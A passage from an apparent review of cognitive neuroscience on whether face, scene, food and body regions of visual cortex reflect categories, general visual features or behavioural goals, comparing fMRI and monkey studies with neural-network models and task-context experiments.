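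Janini and Cichy made a harder comparison. They found face and scene units in eight self-supervised networks, averaged the units' responses without fitting any weights to the brain data, and compared these averages with human brain responses to 40 kinds of image. The correlation was 0.73 between face units and the FFA, and 0.93 between scene units and the PPA. When they left out each region's preferred category, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83, so the averages also matched much of the order among the remaining images. The FFA and the face units both responded more strongly to rounded objects than to straight-edged ones, while the PPA and the scene units responded more strongly to straight-edged objects.

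The networks did not reproduce all of the FFA's responses. The FFA responded more to cartoon faces and to isolated eyes than to objects. Face units responded more to cartoon faces than to objects in only one network, and showed the reverse pattern in four. For isolated eyes, four networks matched the FFA and three showed the opposite effect. These are serious failures for a model of face selectivity, because a line drawing keeps the shape of a face but removes most of its colour and texture. They may be faults of these particular networks, so they don't show that general features could never explain the FFA.

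### The code for faces changes after a tenth of a second

If a face cell has one preferred axis for all objects, researchers should find the same axis whether they measure it with faces or with other objects. In 2026, Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and colleagues tested this in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* by recording cells in two face patches of three monkeys, using 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. The axes measured with objects mostly pointed towards the part of object space where faces lie. The axes measured with faces pointed in many directions, and a cell's two axes were largely unrelated. Units in AlexNet, which have a single axis by design, had related axes under the same analysis, so the method did not create the difference.

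The timing explains much of the conflict. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the two axes were aligned. The axis for faces then changed rapidly, while the axis for other objects stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in one patch, the face axis reversed along the first two dimensions of object space, so a cell that had responded most to the faces furthest into the face quadrant now responded least to them. Cells also became sensitive to finer details, such as the distance between the eyes.

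Shi and colleagues conclude that face cells switch from a general code, which detects a face, to a face-specific code, which distinguishes between faces. With enough cells, later responses were better than early ones for identifying individual faces. A strong response alone does not trigger the switch, since headless animal bodies sometimes activated the cells more than faces did without causing it. The switch was clear for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for face-like objects.

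Johannes Fahrenfort, who was not involved in the work, suggests in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the switch could instead reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. On either interpretation, one fixed axis cannot describe these cells' whole response. The result supports the feature view for the first tenth of a second and something closer to the category view after that.

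The change in tuning doesn't support goal-dependence, though, because the task stayed the same. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the images. A researcher comparing two tasks would need to separate this effect from the effect of the task.

### Does a feature that separates faces amount to a face detector?

If one direction in object space separated every face from every other object, a unit tuned to that direction, with a suitable threshold, would detect faces perfectly. Its responses to ordinary photographs would not distinguish it from a unit that represents the category of faces.

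Unusual images can help distinguish units that track a category from units that track visual features. A unit for the face category should respond to a face that lacks the usual features, such as a line drawing, and ignore a non-face object that has them. A feature unit should do the reverse. Bao and colleagues' results with fake objects and with bodies that look only weakly body-like support the feature account, while the human FFA's response to cartoon faces is easier to explain by category, or at least by a much more abstract feature.

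Another difference is that each unit's tuning in a contrastive network depends on everything else the network has to distinguish. If the other training images change, the "face" direction may change too, even if the faces stay the same. If the FFA developed this way, the features it uses for faces would depend partly on the animals, clocks and furniture a person has seen.

Neither difference rules out a special role for the resulting features. Janini and Cichy claim only that general learning can produce face and scene features, and they accept that the FFA and PPA belong to networks that serve different behavioural aims. Their claim is therefore compatible with Kanwisher's account of what the regions do, unless she also insists on an inborn face system.

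### What people choose to photograph

Contrastive learning uses no goals or labels, but the photographs it trains on are a biased sample of the world. People photograph things that interest them, and keep those things centered and in focus. ImageNet's creators also searched for pictures by category name, and over a hundred of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Relevance to people, and even categories, may therefore have shaped the network through the choice of photographs.

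Some of the differences between the networks and the brain suggest that this choice matters. In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Janini and Cichy found that 34.6% showed a scene that a person could move through, but only 0.2% showed an empty room. The scene units of three of the eight networks preferred empty rooms to a group of furniture, as the human PPA does, while those of four preferred the furniture. Janini and Cichy suggest that the photographs focus too much on objects. Infants, in contrast, see many walls, doors and ceilings.

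Prince and colleagues propose keeping the training method the same and changing the images, either to video from cameras worn by infants or to ImageNet with every face blurred. Infant video would remove the photographer's choices, but relevance would still affect what is filmed, because infants turn their heads towards things that interest them. Footage from a camera fixed to a lamppost would be a cleaner comparison. If a network trained on it still developed face units like those in the brain, those units would not depend on anyone having chosen to look at faces.

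Even if relevance enters through the photographs, it is fixed by the end of training. It could explain why a network has many units for faces and few for empty rooms, but not why a unit's responses would change with the goal.

### Which features count as general?

In reply, Ritchie and colleagues call the evidence that visual features explain the differences between selective regions "relatively weak". They mean maps of fairly simple properties, such as curvature, fine or coarse detail, and position in the visual field. They doubt that these maps are tailored to faces or scenes.

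The evidence mostly suggests that simple visual features do not explain category selectivity. Vinken and colleagues could not predict face selectivity from colour and simple shape. Prince and colleagues found that two models of basic image statistics captured little of the pattern of similarities within the human regions. Janini and Cichy did find an effect of somewhat richer features. When pictures of animals and objects were altered so that people could no longer recognise them, the FFA still responded more to the animals. These features help explain the FFA's preferences among things other than faces, but not why it responds so much more to faces.

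The reply is much less effective against features from a network's late layers, which predict the regions' responses far better. But relying on late-layer features makes the feature view vaguer. A late layer can separate animals from artefacts, and perhaps edible things from inedible ones. If any property that a network computes from an image counts as a general visual feature, so do many properties that mark a category or matter for behaviour, and the three views become hard to tell apart.

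The feature view is easier to test if "general" means that a cell uses the same axis for every kind of object. Shi and colleagues' results contradict that claim for the later part of the response to faces. The view also gives no reason to expect a cell's axis to change direction when only the viewer's goal changes. A change in tuning that turned the axis would therefore count against the view, but a change in gain would not, because it would leave the axis pointing the same way.

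## Is selectivity still categorical when many kinds of image are tested?

A localizer that compares faces with chairs cannot show whether responses to faces differ from responses to everything else. As Ritchie and colleagues put it, "one cannot infer selectivity from selective sampling". Other groups have measured responses to hundreds or thousands of kinds of image, in brains and in networks, and they disagree about how categorical the selectivity remains.

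### How a smooth curve can look like two categories

Suppose an experimenter measures a region's responses to 720 kinds of thing and ranks them from strongest to weakest. The response r depends only on the rank k:

r = 800 / (80 + k)

The region's response is 9.9 to the top-ranked kind of image, 1.8 to the middle one and 1 to the last. Most responses are weak and a few are strong, but neighbours in the ranking never differ by more than about 0.12, so any line between the kinds the region is "for" and the rest would be arbitrary.

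Suppose the experimenter had tested only 18 of these kinds: nine faces, at ranks 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 36, and nine ordinary objects from the middle of the range, at ranks 320, 330, 340 and so on up to 400. The average response is 8.1 to the faces and 1.8 to the objects. Even the weakest face evokes more than three times the response to the strongest object, and d′ is about 10, which is very large. A chart with one bar for each group would make the region look like a face detector, because it would leave out the 283 kinds ranked between the groups, whose responses fall smoothly from 6.8 to 2.0.

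The choice of comparison can also hide a preference. If the nine objects had ranked 2nd, 6th, 10th and so on up to 34th, they would have averaged 8.3, slightly more than the faces did.

Two bars are therefore equally compatible with a smooth curve and with a real gap between faces and everything else. The argument removes a piece of evidence for categories, but it is not evidence against them. Ritchie and colleagues also apply it to studies that decode patterns of activity, disrupt a region with magnetic pulses or test patients with brain damage, because these studies mostly use the same few categories.

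### The face region's responses to 720 concepts

Ritchie and colleagues then looked for a smooth curve in real data. They took three people's fMRI responses to photographs of 720 THINGS concepts and averaged them across a face-selective region of the fusiform gyrus. Plotting nine face concepts against nine object concepts gave the classic result, a much taller bar for faces. But all 720 concepts, plotted in order, formed a skewed curve with a single peak and no visible boundary. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included some faces, but also animals and body parts. The researchers think this fits a region that responds to whatever matters for social interaction.

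They see similar curves in older data, including the responses of the right fusiform face area to Downing and colleagues' 20 categories.

The shape of the curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because only nine of the 720 concepts (1.25%) are faces. Even if the region gave every face concept a response of 8 and nothing else more than 6, a histogram of all 720 would show one large hump, with too few concepts at the high end to form a sizeable second peak. The order of the concepts is more informative, since a region with a strict preference for faces should respond more strongly to every face than to any non-face.

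The mixed top ten could still come from a region that responds only to faces, of any species. The concepts are names of things, and a photograph of an animal usually shows its face, so many animals would rank highly. Some photographs of body parts may include a face as well. Averaging can also make an all-or-nothing response look graded, because each concept's score combines about 12 photographs. If a region gave 1 to any photograph with a face in it and 0 to any other, a concept with faces in three of its 12 photographs would score 0.25, and one with faces in nine would score 0.75.

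These objections don't show that the gradation is an illusion. Single face cells in monkeys also respond more strongly to some faceless objects than to others. But to find out whether the human region has a category boundary, researchers would need to sort the individual photographs by whether a face is visible and how large it is, then check whether any photograph without a face ranks among those with one in response strength.

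### Is there a food region?

In 2010 Kanwisher had called for a search for new categories using images closer to everyday visual experience. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, carried one out. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains the fMRI responses of eight people to thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. Their method treats each voxel's response to an image as a mixture:

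response = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₙpₙ

Here the p's are the responses of n hidden components to the image, and the a's are how much each component contributes to the voxel. None of these numbers can be negative. An algorithm finds the components that best reproduce the data, with no information about what the images show or where the voxels lie. Because it separates the components mixed together in each voxel, it can detect a preference that no single voxel shows clearly.

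The algorithm found about 20 components in each person, and five of them were consistent across people. Four responded most to scenes, faces, text and bodies, respectively. The fifth responded most to food, which Khosla and colleagues had not expected. Downing and colleagues had found no food region, although their 20 categories included fruits and vegetables. Khosla's team found the food component in four people, registered predictions about it, and confirmed them in the other four. The five components from the first group accounted for about half of the repeatable variation in the second group's reliable voxels, so they leave much of the response to natural scenes unexplained.

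Food tends to be round, warm in colour and richly textured, so the component might have responded to those features instead. Khosla and colleagues asked people to rate how prominent food was in each image. These ratings still correlated at 0.58 with the component's response after the researchers removed the influence of the visual features. A measure of how typical the colours were of objects correlated at only 0.16 after they removed the influence of food. They also trained a model to predict the component's response from the activity of a CLIP network, then ran it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The 1,000 photographs with the highest predicted responses all contained food, as did the top 1,000 when they turned the photographs grey.

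But the top 1,000 are less than 0.1% of the photographs, and AlexNet's monarch unit was also nearly perfect on its top images. The correlation of 0.58 is better evidence because it also covers weak and moderate responses.

Two other groups found food selectivity in the same dataset. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, located two strips of food-selective cortex, one on each side of the FFA. Pennock, Racey and colleagues, in *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, looked for voxels that responded to saturated colours and found two similar strips. They then compared six properties of the images, including saturation, warmth of colour and the areas covered by food and by round objects. Food was the strongest predictor in 69% to 92% of the voxels, depending on the strip, and saturation in 0.6% to 7%. Colour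 still had an effect in images without food. Together, the six properties explained only 11% to 15% of the variation in the strips' average responses.

The three groups analysed the same eight people, so their agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations. But Jain and colleagues also scanned four new people with a food localizer, using grey pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds, and found food-selective cortex next to the FFA in all four. Its exact position varied from person to person, which may be why studies that averaged across brains had missed it.

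### Food, tools and things to pick up

Ritchie and colleagues note that the food component's responses show no abrupt drop between food and other things, and that the strips lie in cortex that also responds to tools. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, had tested whether the response to food arises because people handle it. They scanned 20 people who viewed images of tools, food that Americans usually eat with their hands, other objects that people can handle, and animals. The 48 main images were in greyscale, and the team balanced the image groups for how elongated the objects were.

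Separate localizer scans mapped the voxels that responded more to food than to animals and those that responded more to tools than to animals. The overlap between the two maps was measured with intersection-over-union, the score used in Network Dissection. In the left hemisphere, it averaged 43% on the outer side of the occipitotemporal cortex, 36% on its underside and 20% in a parietal region linked to tool use. In the two occipitotemporal regions, the overlap fell to about 20% when only the 50 most responsive voxels for each map were compared.

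Both maps used animals for comparison, so some of the shared voxels may respond more to any lifeless object. On the underside of the cortex, 73% of the shared area also responded more to vehicles and furniture than to animals, though people don't usually pick up vehicles or furniture. On the outer side, vehicles and furniture produced no such response across the group, so the evidence that handling matters is stronger there. But in both occipitotemporal regions, objects that people said they handled more often tended to evoke weaker responses, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on hand use. Another combination of ratings, based on arm movement, force, hand contact and distance from the body, did correlate positively with the responses.

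The team also checked whether visual similarity could explain the results. They compared the patterns of activity in the tool regions with a network trained to label objects, and with people's judgements of which objects were alike in type. Of all the predictors, the judgements explained by far the most variation that the others could not. This counts against a purely visual account based on that network, but it isn't evidence for graspability in particular, because judging an object's type is close to judging its category.

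The discoverers of the food component soon questioned its label. In *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) tested the component in six new people. It again responded more to food than to other things in natural scenes, with or without colour. The difference was smaller for pictures of tabletops and similar spaces within reach, and there was no difference when food and other objects appeared alone on a white background. Fang and colleagues concluded that the component is not selective for all images of food and may depend on the surroundings.

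Jain and colleagues may have found food selectivity with isolated pictures because their localizer compared food with faces, bodies, houses and words, but not with other small objects. A region that responded to any small object could have passed that test. The difference in backgrounds might also explain the discrepancy, but plausibly it was undersampling that, this time, made a region look selective for food.

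Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025), in *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, suggest that the two strips do different things. The strip between the face and scene regions was sensitive to clutter in the picture and, to a lesser extent, to colour. The outer strip showed neither effect and partly overlapped with regions for tools and other objects that people handle. The outer strip's results fit an account based on action better, but it did not overlap significantly with the region for hands, although the hand and tool regions did overlap. If food and tools share cortex because people use their hands for both, one might expect food to overlap with hands as well.

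*Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain* (2024) reports that a network trained on grey images largely kept its selectivity for faces and places but not for food. Human responses to food persist when colour is removed from the images, so people may need colour to learn what food looks like but not to respond to grey pictures of it later. Another network, trained on objects without backgrounds, developed no robust selectivity for food, faces or places.

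Studies of monkeys could help settle what individual neurons contribute. *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex* (2025) describes three food-selective regions in each of four macaques, found with both photorealistic and cut-out images. But macaques pick up their food too, so this finding doesn't show whether the regions respond to food because it is edible or because it is handled.

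For now, "food region" is a poor label for either strip. "Region for graspable things" is not much better, because it applies only to the outer strip and fits only part of the evidence.

### A thousand objects without a distortion

Mello and Duchaine's 2025 commentary on the behavioural proposal describes perceptual evidence that is harder to reconcile with a smooth continuum. They studied people with prosopometamorphopsia, a condition that makes faces look distorted. Features may appear to shift or stretch, and skin may appear to change in texture or colour. Two people looked at photographs of 100 faces and 1,020 images of objects, and saw distortions in every face but in none of the objects.

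This meets the demand for broad sampling. If the objects were a random sample, zero distortions in 1,020 images would mean the true distortion rate was probably below 0.3%. If the damaged mechanism handled faces and objects along a smooth gradient, some of the objects nearest to faces on it should have looked at least slightly distorted.

A graded mechanism could still produce all-or-nothing reports if people notice a disturbance only once it reaches a certain size. Two people are also a small sample, and some others with the condition see distortions in objects as well. Still, as with prosopagnosia, a few cases limited to faces can be informative even if most cases also involve objects.

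The result counts most against the idea that face perception uses the same mechanisms as general object perception. It's less of a problem for Ritchie and colleagues' idea of a region for social life, since few objects matter for dealing with other people. Bodies and gestures would test that idea more directly. If they looked normal to someone who saw every face as distorted, the damaged mechanism would have a narrower role than supporting social interaction.

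### A deer expert that preferred grain

Broader testing has shown that a label was misleading in a network too. A mixture-of-experts network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a gating network that sends each image to a few of them. Researchers usually describe what an expert does based on the images it receives. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained such networks on 100,000 unlabelled photographs with a contrastive objective. Each network had 4, 8 or 16 experts, and each image went to two of them.

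The gating network mostly separated living things from nonliving ones, and the images it assigned most strongly to an expert often showed the same kind of object. To see what the experts themselves responded to, Tangtartharakul and Storrs bypassed the gating network, passed every image through every expert, and measured the overall size of each expert's output. On test photographs from ten familiar classes, one expert seemed selective for deer. On the much more varied THINGS photographs, it responded most strongly to grainy images full of fine detail. The deer photographs were grainy too, so the original ten classes gave no good way to tell whether the expert was responding to the deer or to the grain.

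The team then tried to predict the gating and the size of the experts' outputs from the 66 THINGS dimensions. In the four-expert network, the dimensions explained 42% to 54% of the variation in gating but only 13% to 20% in output size. One expert's output depended most on fine-grained patterns and on repetitive or spiky shapes, and another's on whether the image was related to animals or body parts. So some experts kept a preference that resembles a category.

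Tangtartharakul and Storrs conclude that the experts are tuned to continuous, behaviourally relevant dimensions rather than to categories. The deer example supports the claim that one expert isn't tuned to a category. It's doubtful that the experts are tuned to continuous, behaviourally relevant dimensions, because at least four-fifths of the variation in output size remains unexplained, and it's hard to see how graininess is relevant to behaviour in a network that never acts. Forcing images through an expert also produces responses that the gating network would normally prevent. Those responses show which images the expert's weights make it respond to most strongly, but not necessarily what the expert contributes when the network runs normally.

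### Brains and networks rank the categories differently

van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, tested hundreds of THINGS categories in brains and networks by the same method. They too used fMRI responses from three people. Instead of looking for a boundary in one region's responses, they measured how strongly each category engaged selective features in the inferior temporal cortex. Faces, bodies and scenes still stood out, and so did some categories that no one had known to be selective.

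Their finding and Ritchie and colleagues' smooth curve can both be right, because a category can rank at the top, well above the average, without a gap just below it. With broad sampling, the sharp boundary between faces and other images seems to disappear, but faces still rank high.

The ranking of categories in the networks matched that in the brain only moderately. Van Dyck and Dobs predicted the rankings from dimensions derived from behaviour. A few dimensions, mostly semantic (about what a thing is), were enough to predict the brain's rankings, but predicting the networks' rankings took a larger set of mostly visual dimensions. They conclude that the visual cortex prioritises ecologically important categories, whereas current networks emphasise visually distinctive ones.

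This gives interpretability researchers another reason to be suspicious of short names. In the dispute about the brain, the result favours meaning over simple appearance, but it doesn't show whether the meaning is a category or a use, because a dimension such as "animal-related" could stand for either.

Dipani and Ratan Murty ran a human localizer on 35 networks to find selective units, then compared these units image by image with nine category-selective regions in eight people, using 515 photographs of natural scenes. They first compared people with each other to find out how good a match could be. For a region's average response to each photograph, the median correlation was 0.71 between people and 0.56 for the networks' selective units. For detailed patterns of response, the figures were 0.47 between people and 0.21 for the networks. No network reached the level of agreement between people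 in any region.

These results are less favourable to networks than Janini and Cichy's. The two studies used different networks and regions, but the choice of images probably contributed to the difference too. Janini and Cichy compared average responses to whole kinds of image, and averaging hides differences between network and brain responses to individual pictures within a kind. Prince and colleagues predicted the responses of category-selective regions from selective units, but they fitted the weights to the brain data. Such units can contain much of the information needed to predict a region's responses even if their own responses differ from the region's.

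Dipani and Ratan Murty list three specific mismatches:

| Human region | Response in people that network units failed to reproduce |
|---|---|
| FFA | Similar responses to human and animal faces |
| PPA | Weaker responses to scenes that contain people |
| EBA | Little sensitivity to clothing |

The FFA result is consistent with a region for faces in general, but a region for dealing with people and animals would produce a similar result. It also strengthens the suspicion that animals' faces partly explain why the top ten in the 720-concept ranking is mixed.

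The PPA result is relevant to Ritchie and colleagues' example of a crowded path, where people matter for navigation because they are in the way. In these photographs, the scene region responded less when people were present, perhaps because they hid some of the layout or drew attention away from it. The volunteers were not trying to get past anyone, so Ritchie and colleagues could reply that people would matter more if the volunteers were.

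Clothing is the clearest example of how a network can learn something other than the category its unit is named after. Bodies and clothes appear together in most photographs of people, so a unit can pass a body localizer by responding partly to clothes. In Prince and colleagues' network, silencing the body units impaired recognition of clothing. Clothing has little effect on the human EBA's response, which suggests that the EBA responds to the body itself or to a property that clothing doesn't change much, such as posture.

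### What graded responses can settle

A detector does not have to answer yes or no. It can report how strong the evidence is, and leave a later stage to decide. Suppose a face detector adds up the evidence for a face, x, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A detector that calculates only how likely an image is to contain a face can still give graded responses. If a clear human face scores 4, a cat's face 2, an electrical socket 0, a clock −2 and a chair −4, a logistic function converts these scores to outputs of 0.98, 0.88, 0.5, 0.12 and 0.02. With hundreds of objects in between, the outputs would fall smoothly.

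Kanwisher's account allows a face region to respond more weakly to things other than faces, so graded responses don't contradict it. They do rule out an all-or-nothing face region, but she never proposed one. The body parts in the top ten would be a problem for her account if their photographs contain no faces.

Graded responses also do not favour behavioural relevance over general features. Ritchie and colleagues' sparse, distributed model and the feature view both treat a response as a weighted sum, and differ only in what the dimensions stand for. Both therefore predict a smooth, skewed curve with faces near the top. *Multidimensional feature tuning in category-selective areas of human visual cortex* (2025), which seeks a framework to unite categories with continuous dimensions, found overlapping patterns of activity within face, body and scene areas. Either kind of weighted sum would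 also produce such overlap.

The ranking of non-face images is more useful than the smoothness of the response curve for deciding what the FFA does. If the FFA is a face detector, objects should rank by how much they resemble a face. If it supports social interaction, they should rank by how much they help people deal with others, so a waving hand should rank above a round clock. If it responds to general features, the clock might rank higher. These predictions often agree, since things that look like faces tend to belong to living creatures, so a large random set of photographs won't necessarily distinguish between them. Researchers would have to choose images for which the predictions conflict, as Ritchie and colleagues tried to do with foods and tools that differ in kind but call for similar handling.

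Even a perfect ranking would show how the region responds under only one goal. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the THINGS and Natural Scenes experiments each used a single task, and that the curve for the 720 concepts might have had a different shape if the volunteers had been doing a different task.

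## Does a change of task change responses in face, body and scene regions?

Researchers test for goal-dependence by showing people the same pictures more than once and changing only the instructions. Ritchie and colleagues predict that selective regions will then respond differently, at least when the goals belong to different classes of behaviour. Their responses do change, but mostly in strength. The clearest changes in what the cortex represents occur in the parietal and frontal lobes, outside the face, body and scene regions.

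### Stronger responses in the face region

Kay and Yeatman (2017), in *Bottom-up and top-down computations in word- and face-selective cortex*, scanned nine people while they viewed the same images during three tasks. The images were faces, words and noise patterns at various contrasts, plus some houses, polygons and checkerboards. In the fixation task, people judged the colour of a tiny dot at the centre of the screen, so the images were irrelevant. In the categorisation task they reported what kind of image they saw, and in the one-back task they watched for repeats. Averaged across the images, the FFA's response was 79% stronger in the one-back task than in the fixation task.

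Part of this increase probably comes from attention moving from the dot to the picture. This shift can't explain all of it, because the one-back task also produced stronger responses than the categorisation task, and both required people to attend to the picture. Small eye movements may also contribute. Kay and Yeatman suspect that these movements raised the response of the primary visual cortex during the picture tasks. But the task effects were much larger in the FFA and the word region than in early visual areas, where eye movements should matter most.

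The increase worked like multiplication:

r = g × b

Here b is a region's response to an image in the fixation task, and r is its response to the same image in another task. The factor g depends on activity in the intraparietal sulcus (IPS), a groove in the parietal lobe that helps control attention. When the IPS hardly responds to an image, g is close to 1. Faint images take longer to identify and produce more activity in the IPS, so g is larger for them.

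For example, suppose the word region responds 2 to a faint word and 4 to a clear one during the fixation task. If g is 2.5 for the faint word and 1.1 for the clear one, the responses become 5 and 4.4. Kay and Yeatman found this kind of reversal. The word region's response to words rose with contrast in the fixation task and fell with contrast in the one-back task. A pure gain change could not reverse the order of the responses. But the words whose order reversed differed only in how easy they were to see. Between categories, the tasks amplified each region's existing selectivity and did not add any.

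The FFA's responses to words grew, as did its responses to faces. A model in which each region boosted only its preferred category fitted the data less well, which counts against the view that the FFA processes only faces. The behavioural view doesn't quite predict this result either. In Kay and Yeatman's model, g depends on how hard an image is to identify, not on how much it matters. A clear face could matter a lot to the viewer and still get almost no boost, because it produces almost no activity in the IPS.

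Some evidence suggests that task relevance also matters. *Task relevance differentially shapes ventral visual stream sensitivity* (2016) reports that the fusiform gyrus responded more to faces when they were relevant to the task and less when they were not, even though masking kept people from consciously seeing them. Eye movements are an unlikely explanation, since people had no visible face to look at. This looks like a change in gain, but we can't tell from the response to faces alone whether the region's preferences stayed the same.

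The signals behind such changes seem to come partly from the frontal lobe. In *The Effect of Disruption of Prefrontal Cortical Function with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, people matched faces or scenes after magnetic pulses had disrupted a region of the left frontal lobe. Activity in the visual cortex then carried moderately less information about whether a picture showed a face or a scene.

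### Searching films for people or vehicles

Better evidence for tuning changes comes from studies in which people searched films for a particular kind of thing. In *Attention during natural vision warps semantic representation across the human brain*, Çukur, Nishimoto and colleagues (2013) had five people watch an hour of film clips while looking for humans or for vehicles. They estimated how strongly each voxel responded to many categories during each search, then compared the estimates. Many voxels in the occipitotemporal, parietal and frontal cortex shifted their tuning towards the category people were looking for. The shift occurred even in stretches of film without the target, so the excitement of finding one can't explain it. Shahdloo (2022) applied the same approach to searches for kinds of action and found similar results.

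The volunteers kept their eyes still, so eye movements are unlikely to explain the change in responses. Attention certainly contributed, since the volunteers were told to attend to a category. This is compatible with the behavioural view, because attention may be how a goal changes the weights. A more serious problem is that the category was itself the goal. The experiment shows that looking for vehicles makes voxels more responsive to vehicles, but it provides little evidence about whether a goal such as getting past a dog makes voxels more responsive to the properties that matter for that goal.

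It's also uncertain whether individual neurons changed their tuning, since a voxel's preference can shift when only the gain of some of its neurons changes. Single neurons in V4 do shift their tuning, but V4 comes before the face and scene regions, so this doesn't show that neurons in those regions do the same.

### Driving compared with watching

Zhang and Gallant studied more natural behaviour. Six people in a scanner used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a virtual taxi through a city full of cars and pedestrians, and were compared with five other people who had watched films. At each point on the cortex, Zhang and Gallant correlated the drivers' weights for 11 kinds of thing, such as buildings, people, vehicles and traffic signs, with the film watchers' weights. If driving simply doubled every weight, the correlation would still be 1, so a simple gain change would not show up in it.

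The correlation was significantly below 1 in 42% of the cortex. The differences were largest in the PPA and two other scene regions, and smallest in the FFA, the EBA and a region involved in thinking about other people's minds. In those three regions they were about as small as in the primary visual cortex.

The experiments differed in more than the task. The drivers and the film watchers were different people and saw different images. The film watchers were told to keep their eyes still, while the drivers could look wherever they liked. Human observers labelled the films, while the game software labelled the city. The significance test can't separate these differences from the effect of the task, because its baseline was how much the film watchers' weights varied when Zhang and Gallant resampled the film data. They call the study exploratory and recommend repeating the comparison with the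 same people and matched images.

One alternative explanation is that some things appeared more often in one experiment than in the other. Those differences in frequency explained 11.4% of the variation in the tuning shifts, compared with 9.9% expected by chance. The primary visual cortex isn't thought to sort things into buildings and people, so the shift there suggests roughly how much the other differences between the experiments contributed. Compared with that baseline, driving had no clear effect on tuning in the FFA and EBA, but a considerable effect in the scene regions.

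The direction of the shift is a problem for Ritchie and colleagues' bolder claim that people should activate a scene region when the viewer has to steer around them. During driving, nine areas of a brain network for navigation, including scene areas, shifted their responses towards features such as pavements, buildings and fields, and away from vehicles and people. Other regions, mostly in the parietal and frontal lobes, shifted towards vehicles. The drivers' brains therefore gave more weight to other road users, but apparently not in the scene regions. Ritchie and colleagues could answer that the scene regions get this information through cross-talk with other regions.

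Another of Zhang and Gallant's results supports the behavioural view better. Across the whole cortex, the pattern of activity for vehicles resembled the pattern for inanimate things in the film watchers, but the pattern for animate things in the drivers, although nobody was visible inside the virtual cars. To a driver, another car behaves much more like an agent than like an object. But roads and traffic signs also became more "animate", and neither is an agent. Zhang and Gallant speculate, after the fact, that the patterns reflect how much something can influence what a person does next, which would be close to behavioural relevance. Nobody has tested this explanation.

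### Different questions about the same objects

In *Task context impacts visual object processing differentially across the cortex*, Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2014) gave 25 people six tasks with the same pictures of eight kinds of object, including cows, vases and motorcycles. Three tasks were about appearance: the shape of the fixation cross, the colour of the object's outline, and which way the object tilted. The other three were about the object itself: whether it was natural or man-made, whether it usually moved, and whether it would fit in an oven.

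For each region, Harel and colleagues correlated patterns of activity across voxels. From the average correlation between two patterns for the same object, they subtracted the average correlation between patterns for different objects. The larger this difference, the easier it is to tell from the activity which object a person saw. If the difference is as large when the two patterns come from different tasks as when they come from the same task, the region represents the objects in much the same way in both tasks.

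The task made no difference in the early visual cortex or in an object region on the outer side of the brain. In an object region in the posterior fusiform gyrus, objects were harder to tell apart across tasks than within a task, but still above chance, so the tasks altered the patterns there without replacing them. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, objects could be told apart above chance only within a task.

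A gain change of the same size in every voxel can't explain Harel and colleagues' result, because it wouldn't change the correlations. But gain might change in only some voxels. Suppose a cow evokes responses of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in four voxels. If a new task doubles the gain of the last two, the responses become 4, 3, 4 and 2. The correlation between the two patterns is only 0.67, although no voxel's tuning has changed. The result is therefore compatible with a tuning change but doesn't establish one.

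Attention could also have contributed to the task effects. Judging the colour of an object's outline requires attending to its edge, while deciding whether the object would fit in an oven requires recognising it. Harel and colleagues got the same result when they left out the fixation-cross task, which drew the most attention away from the object. Differences in reaction time didn't explain the task effects either. Each picture appeared for half a second, which was long enough for people to move their eyes, though they had a cross to fixate on.

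More importantly, the fusiform region in this study was not the FFA. Harel and colleagues located it by comparing objects with scrambled objects, and none of their pictures showed people. Flexibility in this region doesn't show that the FFA is flexible, even though the two lie close together.

### Parietal and frontal cortex change more

Bracci, Daniels and Op de Beeck (2017), in *Task Context Overrules Object- and Category-Related Representational Content*, chose 28 man-made objects whose kind did not determine how people use them. A screwdriver is the same kind of object as a drill, but people use it by twisting the hand, as they do with a juicer. A drill and a food blender both need a firm grip and a finger on a button. Sixteen people rated how similar each object was to the one before it, either in kind or in the way the hand uses it, while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen.

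In the parietal and prefrontal regions, the patterns of activity reflected almost only the property that people were judging. Objects that people handle in the same way had similar patterns in the action task but not in the category task, where objects of the same kind had similar patterns instead. Average activity was about the same in both tasks, so these regions changed what they represented, not just how strongly they responded.

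In the occipitotemporal cortex, by contrast, both kinds of similarity were generally present whichever question people were answering, including in a region selective for hands and tools. Shape also mattered in both tasks. The task did shift the balance between action and category in one object region on the underside of the brain. When Bracci and colleagues compared the patterns for individual objects within and between tasks, the difference across the occipitotemporal regions was not significant (p = 0.09), but with 16 people the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

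The design may exaggerate how much visual responses in the parietal and prefrontal cortex depend on the task. People had to remember each object until the next one appeared, and fMRI is too slow to separate seeing from remembering. Regions that hold the relevant property in memory would show strong task effects even if they contributed little to seeing the objects. Harel and colleagues found that response patterns for objects in the parietal cortex were as similar between tasks as within them. The two studies' results differ for the parietal cortex, but neither shows large changes in the occipitotemporal cortex.

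Bugatus, Weiner and Grill-Spector (2017), in *Task alters category representations in prefrontal but not high-level visual cortex*, reached a similar conclusion with 12 people. Category affected response patterns in high-level visual cortex more than task did, and the reverse was true in the prefrontal cortex. The title is a little too strong, since the task did affect responses in the visual regions, although the way those regions represented categories stayed stable.

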